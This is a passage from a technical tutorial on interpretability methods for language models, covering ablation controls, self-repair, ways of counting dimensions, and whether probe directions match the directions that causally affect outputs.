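Deleting a control subspace with the same number of dimensions can still change the activation much less than deleting the tested subspace. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) report a failed prediction that illustrates this. They trained small transformers on paper-folding puzzles, with an additional training signal to make the activations encode the state of the sheet after each fold. Before training, they predicted that deleting the eight-dimensional subspace from which a probe read this state would do more harm than deleting a random one. With nothing deleted, the model solved 88.2% of the puzzles.

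| Eight-dimensional subspace deleted | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Probe subspace | 0.0 |
| Random subspace | 0.5 |
| Top eight principal components | 15.0 |

The *principal components* are the directions along which the activations vary most. By definition, no other eight directions contain as much variance as these eight components, so deleting them might do more damage just because it changes the activations more. Deleting them did thirty times as much damage as the random control. That result would have supported a claim that they store the state of the sheet, but it would not have ruled out the size of the change as the cause.

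The result for the probe subspace is ambiguous for a related reason. Researchers often rescale every entry of the activation to have the same variance before training a probe. To apply the probe to the original activations, they divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation, which gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. The resulting direction may contain so little variance that deleting it changes almost nothing. Jiang found this in a pretrained Mamba model on Parity, where the probe's direction contained no more variance than a random one. Deleting it removed 0.02% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while deleting about 255 directions removed 89%. Gokul and Meher don't report a refit test either, so their result shows only that the model can do without those eight directions, and it may still need the state of the sheet.

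For a single direction, matching the variance is easy. Jiang draws 10,000 random directions and keeps the 200 whose variance is closest to that of the probe's direction, usually within 20%. In the four combinations that Jiang details, deleting any of these controls did less damage than deleting the probe's direction, and their average effect was close to zero. In those cases, the amount of variance deleted can't explain the damage.

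This doesn't work for the top principal components, because no other subspace of the same dimension has as much variance. An alternative is to match the size of the change for each input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) does this for whole blocks of image-recognition networks, by shuffling the entries of the change that an ablation makes and applying the shuffled change instead. In the example with the dog, zero ablation of the plane adds (−3, −4, −2) to the activation (7, 1, 2). A shuffled version might add (−4, −2, −3), which gives (3, −1, −1). Both changes have length √29, but the shuffled one no longer matches what was in the plane.

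Shuffling can move a large value into an entry that is normally small, which may do extra damage. Kousar and Zia therefore also try flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries, for example adding (−3, 4, −2). Sign flipping keeps the size of each entry's change, but it is a weaker control because about half the entries change exactly as in the real ablation.

In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines Mamba and attention blocks, ablating a single block reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled control reduced it by nearly as much. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a transformer, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control, so the test can detect lost information. Without the control, one might have taken MambaVision's 0.34-point drop as a measure of what each block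 contributes.

The same question arises about very large ratios. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) looked for subspaces related to refusal in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They compared each model's activations when it was told to comply and when it was told to refuse, and took the two directions along which the differences varied most. Deleting this plane changed the log odds of refusing by an average of 3.1 to 5.0, depending on the model. This was 147 to 319 times the effect of deleting a random plane.

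This strongly supports the existence claim if the comparison is with random planes at the same layer. But those controls match only the dimension and the layer. A random plane in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space contains on average 0.05% of an activation's squared length, and a plane chosen for its large variation probably contains much more, so it is unclear how much of the ratio comes from deleting more of the activation.

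Sharma and colleagues had separate planes for five categories of request, including copyright and deception. Deleting one category's plane affected the other categories almost as much as its own, so the experiment doesn't support calling the copyright plane "the copyright refusal subspace".

A control with matched variance can make the chosen subspace look less important than it is. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, any random subspace with a lot of variance will overlap with the chosen one, so deleting the control will remove some of the same information. Researchers should report this overlap along with the drop from each deletion.

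### When a deletion shows too little damage

The refit test detects copies of a variable at the site of the deletion. Copies may also exist at other token positions, or later layers may recompute the variable. To find these, a researcher can keep the deletion in place and train new probes at other positions and layers. If a probe can read the variable, the next step is to delete it there as well.

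Later components can also change their behavior in response to a deletion, which researchers call *self-repair*. In GPT-2's task with Mary and John, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, measured in log odds. Eight backup heads, which normally have little effect, make up for most of the loss. Someone who ablated only the three main heads, or only one backup head, might therefore wrongly conclude that the ablated heads hardly matter.

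*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If ablating the head removes a contribution of 3 but the score falls by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. The repair is usually incomplete. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that, for ablations beyond layer 13 of its model, later layers made up for only part of the lost contribution. When repair is partial, a single ablation will underestimate a component's importance but should still show some effect.

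There are two ways to test for self-repair. One is to delete the original component and the suspected backups together. In GPT-2, this did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The other is to delete the original component while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run, so they can't respond. When Gong and colleagues did this, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. This test should freeze only the suspected backups, because if every later component kept its original output, those outputs would still contain whatever the components had computed from the deleted information.

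Gong and colleagues find the backups by measuring the effect of ablating each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads removed. They rank the heads by how much this effect grows. The ranking places a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. The same procedure should work after deleting a subspace, although they tested it on heads.

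Joint deletions need their own controls, because damage greater than the sum of the separate effects is not enough to show that two components compensate for each other. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from MambaVision, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate effects, far more than shuffled changes of the same size caused when applied together. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, shuffled changes reproduced most of the extra damage when they shuffled both blocks in the same way.

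A more mundane reason a deletion can appear to do no damage is that it changes a different vector from the one the probe was trained on. Jiang notes that a Mamba layer returns its own output and the running total separately, so someone who trains a probe on the running total alone is using the residual stream from one layer earlier. Software for Pythia models applies a final normalisation to the last vector it returns, so a probe trained on that vector uses normalised values, while a deletion at that layer changes the vector before normalisation.

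### When the damage has another cause

A network can also fail because the edited activation is unlike anything it normally processes. Size-matched controls are the main test for this. Repeating the deletion with resampled values also helps because those values occur on real inputs, though combining them with the rest of the activation can still produce an unusual state.

Another check in amnesic probing is to give the deleted information back. If the network failed because it lost the syntactic role of each word, supplying the correct roles should restore its accuracy, but they won't help much if the deletion destroyed something else. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels to the edited activations, BERT's accuracy rose to about 97% with mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% with INLP. The random controls also suggested that INLP had removed much more than syntactic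 roles.

Adding the labels required changing the model, which makes this check harder to interpret. In the changed model, accuracy without the labels was below 6% for every method, even though BERT had kept 79.5% accuracy after mean projection in the main experiment. With the labels, accuracy after mean projection and after LEACE was higher than the original 94.1%, so in those two cases the labels, or the change to the model, did more than replace what the deletion had removed.

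## Measuring how many dimensions matter

In most of Jiang's networks, a new probe could still read the variable after one direction was deleted, and in some it could do so after a hundred were deleted. This suggests that the variable occupies many dimensions, but the network might need only a few of them for its task, and swapping just one might change its answer. Anyone making a low-rank claim therefore has to state whether they are counting the dimensions that carry the variable, those the network needs, or those that are enough to change its answer. They also need evidence for that count, beyond evidence that the subspace has an effect.

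### Varying, sufficient and necessary dimensions

Suppose a model rates a loan applicant's income, savings, debts and job, stores the four ratings in four entries of its activation, and approves the loan if they add up to more than zero. The ratings vary independently, so they span four dimensions. But swapping the component along a single direction, d = (½, ½, ½, ½), is enough to control the decision completely. If Δ is the difference between two applicants' activations, the swap adds (d · Δ)d, and each entry of this vector is a quarter of Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄. The total rating therefore changes by exactly as much as it does under whole-state patching, and the decision is the same.

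We can add a fifth entry that records the length of the application. It has a hundred times the variance of each rating, so it holds 96% of the total variance. Anyone counting dimensions by variance would pick this entry and conclude that the activation is nearly one-dimensional, even though the decision depends only on the ratings.

A researcher may also have to delete many more dimensions than the network needs. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 53 hours, where 50 + 5 makes 2. A network can represent a number by the position of a clock hand, which takes two dimensions. A hand that moves twice as fast works equally well, because 53 is prime and every number still gets its own position. There are 26 usefully different speeds, and a clock running at any one of them is enough to do the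 addition.

Schiffman looked for *cores*, subspaces that preserve performance when everything else is deleted and whose own deletion reduces performance to near chance. When the networks first learned to handle new sums, their cores had about 15 dimensions. After much longer training, the cores had about 50 dimensions, and the networks used nearly all 26 clocks. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but many more had to be deleted before the network failed.

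The cause seems to be weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. One clock of strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while 26 clocks of strength 1/26 have the same total strength but a penalty of 26 × (1/26)² = 1/26. When Schiffman switched the penalty off after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed compact.

Swapping can give yet another count of the dimensions that matter. Suppose the network adds up equal contributions from 26 two-dimensional clocks. If you keep one clock and delete the rest, the answer stays right, so two dimensions are sufficient. If you swap only one clock, the answer doesn't change because the other 25 outweigh it. You would have to swap about 14 clocks, or 28 dimensions, to change the answer, and delete all 52 dimensions to remove the ability.

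### Rank, the 90% count and the participation ratio

To count dimensions by variance, researchers find the activations' principal components and list the variance along each, from largest to smallest. This list is called the *spectrum*. Several methods turn it into a single number, and they also work for other non-negative quantities, such as the size of the output's response along each direction.

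Take the spectrum 10, 5 and ten 1s, which adds up to 25. The *algebraic rank* is the number of entries above zero, which is 12. The *90% count* is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the total, here 22.5. The first two hold 15, and it takes eight of the 1s to get past 22.5, so the count is 10. The *participation ratio* is the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares:

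(10 + 5 + 10 × 1)² / (10² + 5² + 10 × 1²) = 625/135 ≈ 4.6.

If n entries are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is n. It falls towards 1 as one entry comes to dominate. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) notes that the ratio never exceeds the algebraic rank, and that when it is about k, the k highest-variance directions typically hold 70–80% of the variance. In the example, the top five hold 72%.

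A fourth measure, the *effective rank*, is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th entry divided by the total. The table shows how two changes in the spectrum affect all four measures.

| Measure | 10, 5 and ten 1s | With a hundred entries of 0.001 added | With every entry squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 12 | 112 | 12 |
| 90% count | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
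| Effective rank | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Real activations nearly always contain a little noise in every direction, so their algebraic rank is usually close to the full dimension and not very informative. The last column matters because software often returns *singular values*, whose squares are proportional to the variances. Someone who confuses the two could report 10 dimensions instead of 2.

The count also depends on the cut-off. In the example, increasing the cut-off from 90% to 98% raises the count from 10 to 12. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a 98% cut-off and finds that rank estimates from small samples tend to be too high, because noise adds directions that disappear with more data. The paper reports that its low ranks are stable, but that the data do not determine a single true rank.

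### Why variance is a poor guide

In trained language models, a single direction often accounts for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one that accounts for 93% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, compared with less than 5% in untrained copies of the model. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) reports that a single neuron accounts for 99.98% in Qwen3-8B from layer 6 onwards. Counting the dimensions needed to reach 90% of the variance gives one in both cases. Much of this variance comes from very large values on the first token of the text.

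A model can need far more directions than the few that hold most of its variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept only the eight highest-variance directions in GPT-2's middle layers, which hold about 95% of the variance, and the model's perplexity rose to 3,441. (*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text; a perplexity of 50 is equivalent to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens.) Keeping 256 directions, with 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. For comparison, Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured 29.3 for the intact model in a separate experiment.

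To first order, a direction's contribution to changes in the output is its variance times the square of the output's slope along that direction. A direction with variance 100 and slope 0.01 contributes 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, while one with variance 1 and slope 2 contributes 1 × 2² = 4. *Variance Is Not Importance* uses a similar formula, but also reports that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive in all directions. Equal sensitivity would make importance just as concentrated as variance, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

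Quemy's measurements help explain the result. In GPT-2's last layer, moving the activation a fixed distance along one of the eight highest-variance directions changed the predicted probabilities by 0.12 on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero if nothing changes). Moving it the same distance changed them by 0.56 along random directions and by 6.0 along directions chosen for their effect on the output. At least in that layer, the high-variance directions therefore have unusually little effect on the output for the amount of variance they carry.

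Quemy also compressed the final activations of six models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, into fewer dimensions and ran the rest of each model on the compressed version. Keeping perplexity within 5% of the original took 70–90% of the dimensions in every model. This is an upper bound, since a better compression method might need fewer, though the three methods tested gave the same figure. Performance declined smoothly as the number of dimensions fell, so there was no obvious cutoff for how many dimensions matter.

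Tokens differ widely in how many dimensions they need, which the average doesn't show. In GPT-2, eight dimensions were enough for 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128. Rare tokens generally needed the most. The number also depends on what the researcher wants to preserve. At a middle layer of GPT-2, six coordinates predicted 72% of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next token, but preserving the full set of probabilities required hundreds.

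### The causal dimensionality of a layer

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) proposes a measure that counts the directions in which changing the activation changes the output, regardless of the activation's variance along them. For each input, let J be the matrix of how fast each possible next token's score changes with each entry of the activation, and let Σ be the average of JᵀJ over many inputs. If the activation moves by a small step v, the squared changes in the scores, summed over tokens and averaged over inputs, are about vᵀΣv. The *causal dimensionality*, κ, is the effective rank of Σ.

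By this definition, κ includes directions along which activations never vary in ordinary runs, such as the dormant directions in the earlier examples. It measures how many dimensions could affect the output, which may be more than the network uses.

Calculating Σ directly takes a lot of computation for a large model, so Sarkar and Deka estimated κ with sparse autoencoders. They used seven autoencoders, ranging from 16,384 to about a million features, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of a measure of change in the output, and averaged the absolute value over 200 texts. They then counted the features whose average exceeded a fixed threshold. They reasoned that if this count levels off as the autoencoders grow, the level should indicate how many causal dimensions the layer has.

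The counts, from the smallest autoencoder to the largest, were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. Over the same range, the number of features that were active at all grew 15.6 times, so most of the added features had little effect on the output. But the count had not levelled off, and it nearly doubled at the last step. The estimate of κ ≈ 1,990, or 86% of the dimensions, comes from fitting the curve

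N(m) = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ))

to the last four counts, where m is the number of features and τ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Resampling those four points gave a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130, which extends to more than twice the number of dimensions in the layer.

The participation ratio of the same feature scores is about 280. The abstract calls this a lower bound on κ, but the paper later calls it a heuristic, not a proven bound. A participation ratio below an effective rank is normal, as with 4.6 and 7.2 above, but here the two numbers don't summarise the same spectrum. The participation ratio measures how unevenly the feature scores are distributed, while the other number is an extrapolated count of features.

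The result depends on how the threshold is calibrated. Sarkar and Deka set it so that 2% of the smallest autoencoder's 16,384 features, or 328, would pass. They repeated this for the larger Gemma-2-9B and got 328 again, which, as they acknowledge, would happen with any model. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gave 336, so the scores do have similar distributions. In the main text, the count grows by a factor of 3.1 to 21.4 from the smallest autoencoder to the largest, depending on the threshold, and this failed a robustness test they had specified in advance. An appendix reports much steadier growth, by a factor of 4.0 to 4.7, over an overlapping range of thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

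A more basic problem is that features aren't dimensions. A second set of autoencoders for the same layer, in which larger autoencoders allowed more features to be active at once, gave a count of 28,801 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A count below 2,304 doesn't measure rank either, because many features can share a direction or lie close together. In a test with 50 known causal directions in a 64-dimensional space, the autoencoders' features matched none of them in any of 24 runs.

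It therefore seems best to treat 1,990 as a rough extrapolation. Quemy removed dimensions and measured the damage, which is better evidence that general text prediction takes most of the dimensions.

### Few dimensions for one task

Results for single tasks are very different. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts. In one example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and the text ends by mentioning the cup again. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a subspace so that swapping the activations in it makes the model give the painting's colour. The table shows the results on new texts for Qwen2.5-3B at layer 34 of 36. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over the random line that was achieved.

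| Swapped subspace | Answers with the painting's colour | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random line | 58.3% | 0% |
| Difference between class averages | 58.3% | 0% |
| DAS, rank 1 | 88.3% | 72% |
| DAS, rank 2 | 96.7% | 92% |
| DAS, rank 4 | 100% | 100% |

In two other models, a single trained direction reached 100%, while random lines scored 58% and 70%. Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to colour information leaking through any direction. But a random line is one of about 2,000 dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B, so by the k/d formula, swapping it should have almost no effect. The model may well give the painting's colour more than half the time without any swap, and reporting that rate would show whether this explains the baseline. Under either explanation, the effect behind the 88.3% score is smaller than it appears.

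The required rank also depended on the range of contexts the subspace had to cover. Steele and colleagues took subspaces trained on one kind of context, such as hypothetical statements, and applied them to others, such as beliefs and the past. Rank 4 worked about as well as rank 8 in all three models. Rank 2 was clearly worse in two of them, even though one or two dimensions had been nearly enough for the painting alone.

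Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the smallest subspace that lets a model judge whether a short argument is valid. They replaced everything outside the subspace with its average at every token position, and trained the subspace to keep the model's output the same. Two dimensions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Accuracy on new arguments, averaged over both models, stayed at 99%. Deleting only these dimensions reduced it to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the same few dimensions were both sufficient and necessary here.

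These ranks are upper bounds on the smallest sufficient rank, because training might have missed a smaller subspace that works. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a rank is too small. At layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, for example, training got stuck at nearly every rank until Kean and Boix-Adsera forced the subspace to include two neurons with very large values. The divergence from the original output then fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034 at the same rank.

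The smallest rank they found fell with depth. By the middle layers, a probe could already decode whether the argument was valid, so the later layers probably only had to carry that result forward. Two dimensions may be enough to represent the result even if computing it required many more.

This is also why a layer can be high-rank even when each task is low-rank. In the earlier model with 400 switches, answering any single question takes one dimension, but answering all of them takes 400. A thousand tasks that use two dimensions each could together use up to 2,000. Judging validity has two possible outcomes, while predicting ordinary text involves tens of thousands of tokens and everything that might affect them.

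### When one dimension is bound to be enough

Close to the output, a rank-one result can be a matter of arithmetic. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation h with a vector for that token. The log odds of "bark" over "barks" are therefore

(u₁ − u₂) · h,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two tokens' vectors. Swapping along the line through u₁ − u₂ always has the full whole-state effect, even in an untrained model. (Some models add a final step that bends the scores slightly.) One dimension is enough there because the experimenter chose to measure a single number.

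Schiffman found that one direction controls subject–verb agreement in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The outcome was again a single number, the scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was", so finding a single direction would be unsurprising in the last layer and more informative in earlier ones. Reversing the direction also switched singular and plural throughout longer texts that the models wrote, which the choice of measure does not guarantee.

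Training the direction weakens the evidence further. The usual DAS objective rewards effects larger than those of replacing the whole state, so a direction that captures only part of what the network uses may still change every answer. The smallest rank at which training succeeds then indicates how few dimensions are enough to change the answers, but the network may normally use more. Training can also overfit. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a DAS subspace trained on 16 examples changed the answers as intended on all 16, but on only 68.8% of new examples, so the paper used 128 examples for training.

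A useful check is to swap everything except the trained direction. If most answers still change, the other dimensions also carry enough information to determine the answer, so it would be wrong to call the variable one-dimensional. It also helps to train the subspace at each rank to match the effect of swapping the whole state, not exceed it, and to choose the rank using examples that are not in the final test.

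### Reporting an unknown or high rank

A researcher can report that a subspace matters without knowing the smallest number of dimensions that would be enough. The wording of the claim should depend on what the search for that number found. The figures below are invented examples for a 1,000-dimensional activation.

| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A small subspace works | "A 10-dimensional subspace had 92% of the whole-state effect on new pairs. Smaller ones that we trained did worse, but a better search might find one that works." |
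| No tested size works | "The best subspace of up to 32 dimensions had 30% of the whole-state effect. We don't know how many dimensions are needed." |
| Many dimensions are needed | "Our best 400-dimensional subspace had 90% of the whole-state effect, compared with an average of 40% for random ones." |
| Nobody looked for the smallest size | "Swapping this 50-dimensional subspace had a larger effect than swapping random ones of the same size. We make no claim about how few dimensions are enough." |

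*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies language models that flatter or agree with their users, gives an example of the second case. It deletes increasing numbers of principal components and measures the change in the model's output with the score

(chosen − random) / (full − random),

where the three terms are the changes from deleting the chosen directions, random directions and the whole effect. A score of 0 means that the chosen directions do no more than random ones, and 1 means that they account for everything. The paper set 0.9 as the threshold for a bottleneck. With 32 directions, every layer was still far below it, and the paper reports this along with the full curves.

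A curve showing the effect at each number of dimensions is more useful than a single rank because readers can apply their own threshold. This is especially helpful when the curve rises smoothly and any cut-off would be arbitrary. Swaps and deletions should have separate curves, each plotted for both the chosen subspaces and random ones. Even a curve may not help when a finding concerns a set of directions with no meaningful rank, as with the J-space of Claude models.

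## Whether the subspace carries what its label says

A team can measure how a subspace's effect changes with its rank without knowing what the subspace carries. Calling it the "date" or "truth" subspace is an interpretability claim. That claim can fail because the label is wrong, or because people can't interpret the subspace at all, in which case no label they think of predicts what it does on new inputs.

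Researchers usually name a subspace after what they trained it to do, which leads to different mistakes with probes and with swaps. A network may not use the variable that a probe decodes. A subspace trained on swaps does affect the output, but it may carry a different variable that gives the same answers on the training pairs.

### Readable but unused

Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that a flexible enough probe can learn to decode random labels. They proposed *control tasks*, which train the same probe on random labels and credit it only for accuracy above that baseline. Similarly, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) found in *When and How Long?* that a linear probe on an untrained Pythia-1.4B explained 95.6% of the variation in calendar dates. These baselines test what the probe contributes, but researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the network uses the variable.

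Fadnavis and colleagues did this with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" They treated the year as a circle and trained a probe to predict the sine and cosine of each date's position on it. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the second of 26 layers, the probe explained 98% of the variation. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly, and deleting the probe's directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

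They also trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer to do as much damage as possible when deleted. Deleting it lowered accuracy to 0%, while deleting random four-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by an average of 0.04 points. They call the training method DAS, but it involves no swaps, so the result isn't directly comparable with those for the DAS subspaces in earlier sections.

### What an angle of 88° can show

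Fadnavis and colleagues compare the two subspaces by their *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The next is the smallest angle when each line must also be perpendicular to the line already chosen from its subspace. For example, the closest lines between the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) and the plane spanned by (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are 53.1° apart (cosine 0.6). The remaining lines are perpendicular, so the second angle is 90° and the mean is 71.6°. Fadnavis and colleagues call this mean the *readout–mediator angle*, where the mediator is the subspace whose deletion causes the damage.

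To judge whether an angle is large, we need to know what it would be for random subspaces. As shown earlier, a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of any vector's squared length. The squared cosines of the principal angles between two such subspaces therefore average k/d, and a typical angle is about

arccos √(k/d).

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so for k = 2 this is arccos 0.029, or 88.3°.

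| Dimensions | Angle between probe and mediator | Expected for random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3° | 88.3° |
| 4 | 87.9° | 87.6° |
| 6 | 86.7° | 87.1° |

The formula averages squared cosines instead of angles, so its values can be up to about half a degree too low. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little.

The probe therefore lies no closer to the mediator than expected by chance. But almost any two small subspaces of a large space are nearly perpendicular, and both can still affect the output. In the same paper, the top four principal components lie 86.7° from the mediator, also close to the random value, yet deleting them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. The paper's theorem linking a large angle to a small effect assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, which is far from true in language models.

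Perpendicular directions can also carry the same information. In the earlier network that stores a variable twice, as h = (y, y), a probe might read the first entry while later layers read the second. The angle between the two directions is 90°, but on every ordinary input the probe gives exactly the value the network uses. The angle therefore does not support Fadnavis and colleagues' conclusion that the probe carries no more information about the computation than noise.

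The deletions are better evidence. Deleting directions chosen by LEACE, a method that removes linear information about a variable, didn't lower accuracy either. This suggests that the model doesn't need a linear representation of the date at that site. It may need one elsewhere, since the appendix describes a deletion at a single token position. Later layers could still get the dates from the words that state them.

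The mediator's label is less certain. Fadnavis and colleagues say the mediator computes *how long*, while the probe reads *when*. Deleting the mediator raised the loss (−log p) on the correct token by 69. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so the model did far worse than if it had simply lost the information. It also stopped beginning its answers with a number. The sparse-autoencoder features closest to the mediator at that layer respond to forms of "to be", as in "how many days *are* there".

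Accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 sums and 80 counting problems after the deletion, so the deletion didn't damage the model in general, although accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on problems about removing some items from a group. The subspace is important for questions about duration, but the model may need it to understand the question rather than to calculate the answer.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) report another case of information that is readable but apparently unused. They studied a 27-million-parameter model that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Probes were about 90% accurate at decoding facts such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules, but deleting the probes' directions had about the same effect as deleting random ones. Zeroing one of the states at every step lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 19.3%,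 so the model relies on that state. As in Jiang's networks, copies of the decoded variables may have survived the deletions.

### A truth direction that does affect answers

Other probe directions do affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They took a direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones. The true statement scored higher along this direction in 98% of true-false pairs. Deleting the direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

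For comparison, deleting 16 random features of a sparse autoencoder changed 0.7% of answers. A random direction with the same variance would be a closer control, but the gap is large enough that the truth direction very probably matters.

This doesn't conflict with the result about dates, because a network can use a variable at one site and not at another. Use was more likely in the truth experiment because Tiwari and colleagues intervened about halfway through the model, at the last token, where it was about to answer a question about truth. Fadnavis and colleagues intervened near the start, when most of the calculation was still to come.

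The two teams also fitted their directions differently. The date probe predicts the variable from the activation. The truth direction comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the activation from the variable, so it points along the average difference between true and false statements. In the earlier example with "cat" and "happy", the first method finds the direction used to read a feature, while the second finds the direction along which the feature is stored. Deleting the second direction removes the difference that later layers could respond to.

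The features most closely aligned with a direction don't necessarily produce its effect. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth direction, 6.8% of answers changed. When they instead chose 16 features that both aligned with the truth direction and had a strong gradient effect on the answer, 12.1% changed, even though deleting these removed less than half as much of the activation's length. A feature can align well with a direction but rarely be active, so labelling a subspace by its nearest labelled features is risky.

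### How the fitting method changes the direction

Probes with nearly the same accuracy can point in different directions. Tiwari and colleagues also tried logistic regression with different strengths of *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every strength, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed substantially. The lists for no penalty and the strongest penalty shared only 7% of their combined features.

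Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested which of these directions a network uses. They chose two settings where they knew what an intervention should do. In the first, a small transformer predicts sequences produced by a system with three hidden states. The best predictor tracks the probability of each state, and the researchers could calculate these probabilities exactly, along with the correct prediction for any change in them. In the second, Llama-2-7B completes prompts such as "[name] was born in 19". When a swap replaces one person's birth year with another's, the model should predict the second person's decade.

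They compared ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, with ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error. Along each principal component, the probe's weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the target, v is its variance and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance can produce a huge weight.

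Suppose the target has variance 1. One component has variance 4 and covariance 1.6 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The first explains 64% of the target's variation and the second explains 1%. With λ = 0, their weights are 0.4 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component. If a source differs from the base by 4 along the first component, swapping along the probe's direction moves that component by only 0.006. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.39 and 0.01, and the same swap moves it by almost the full 4. The penalty hardly affects decoding, since the probe explains 64% of the variation instead of 65%.

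The table shows the results for the actual networks. The intervention error measures how far the model's output after an intervention was from the correct output.

| Network and method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
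| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe trained without a penalty decoded best but was almost useless for intervention. In Llama-2-7B, intervening with it gave the same error as not intervening. The ridge probes did nearly as well as DAS, which was trained on swaps here, and pointed in fairly similar directions.

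Testing the probes on new data would have exposed the problem only in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe still decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, so high accuracy on new inputs doesn't show that the network uses the probe's direction.

Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one with the lowest intervention error. They chose the ridge probes in the table this way, so those probes were selected partly using interventions, though only from about a dozen candidates. The evidence also covers only two networks and continuous variables. Llama-2-7B was an especially hard case for a probe without a penalty, with 8,000 names and 4,096 dimensions.

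Their results also make the readout–mediator angle harder to interpret. In Llama-2-7B, the angle between the probe and the DAS direction fell from 85° to 26° when only the penalty changed. An angle near 88° may therefore result from how the researchers fitted the probe. Fadnavis and colleagues also used ridge regression, so a missing penalty can't explain their result, but a different penalty might have given a different angle.

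### A causal subspace with the wrong name

A subspace trained on swaps can also get the wrong label, as happened with the "this word implies that one" subspace of Geiger and colleagues.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which three language models judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. DAS found a subspace that could steer the models' wrong judgements towards the right ones, so "arithmetic truth" was a natural label for it.

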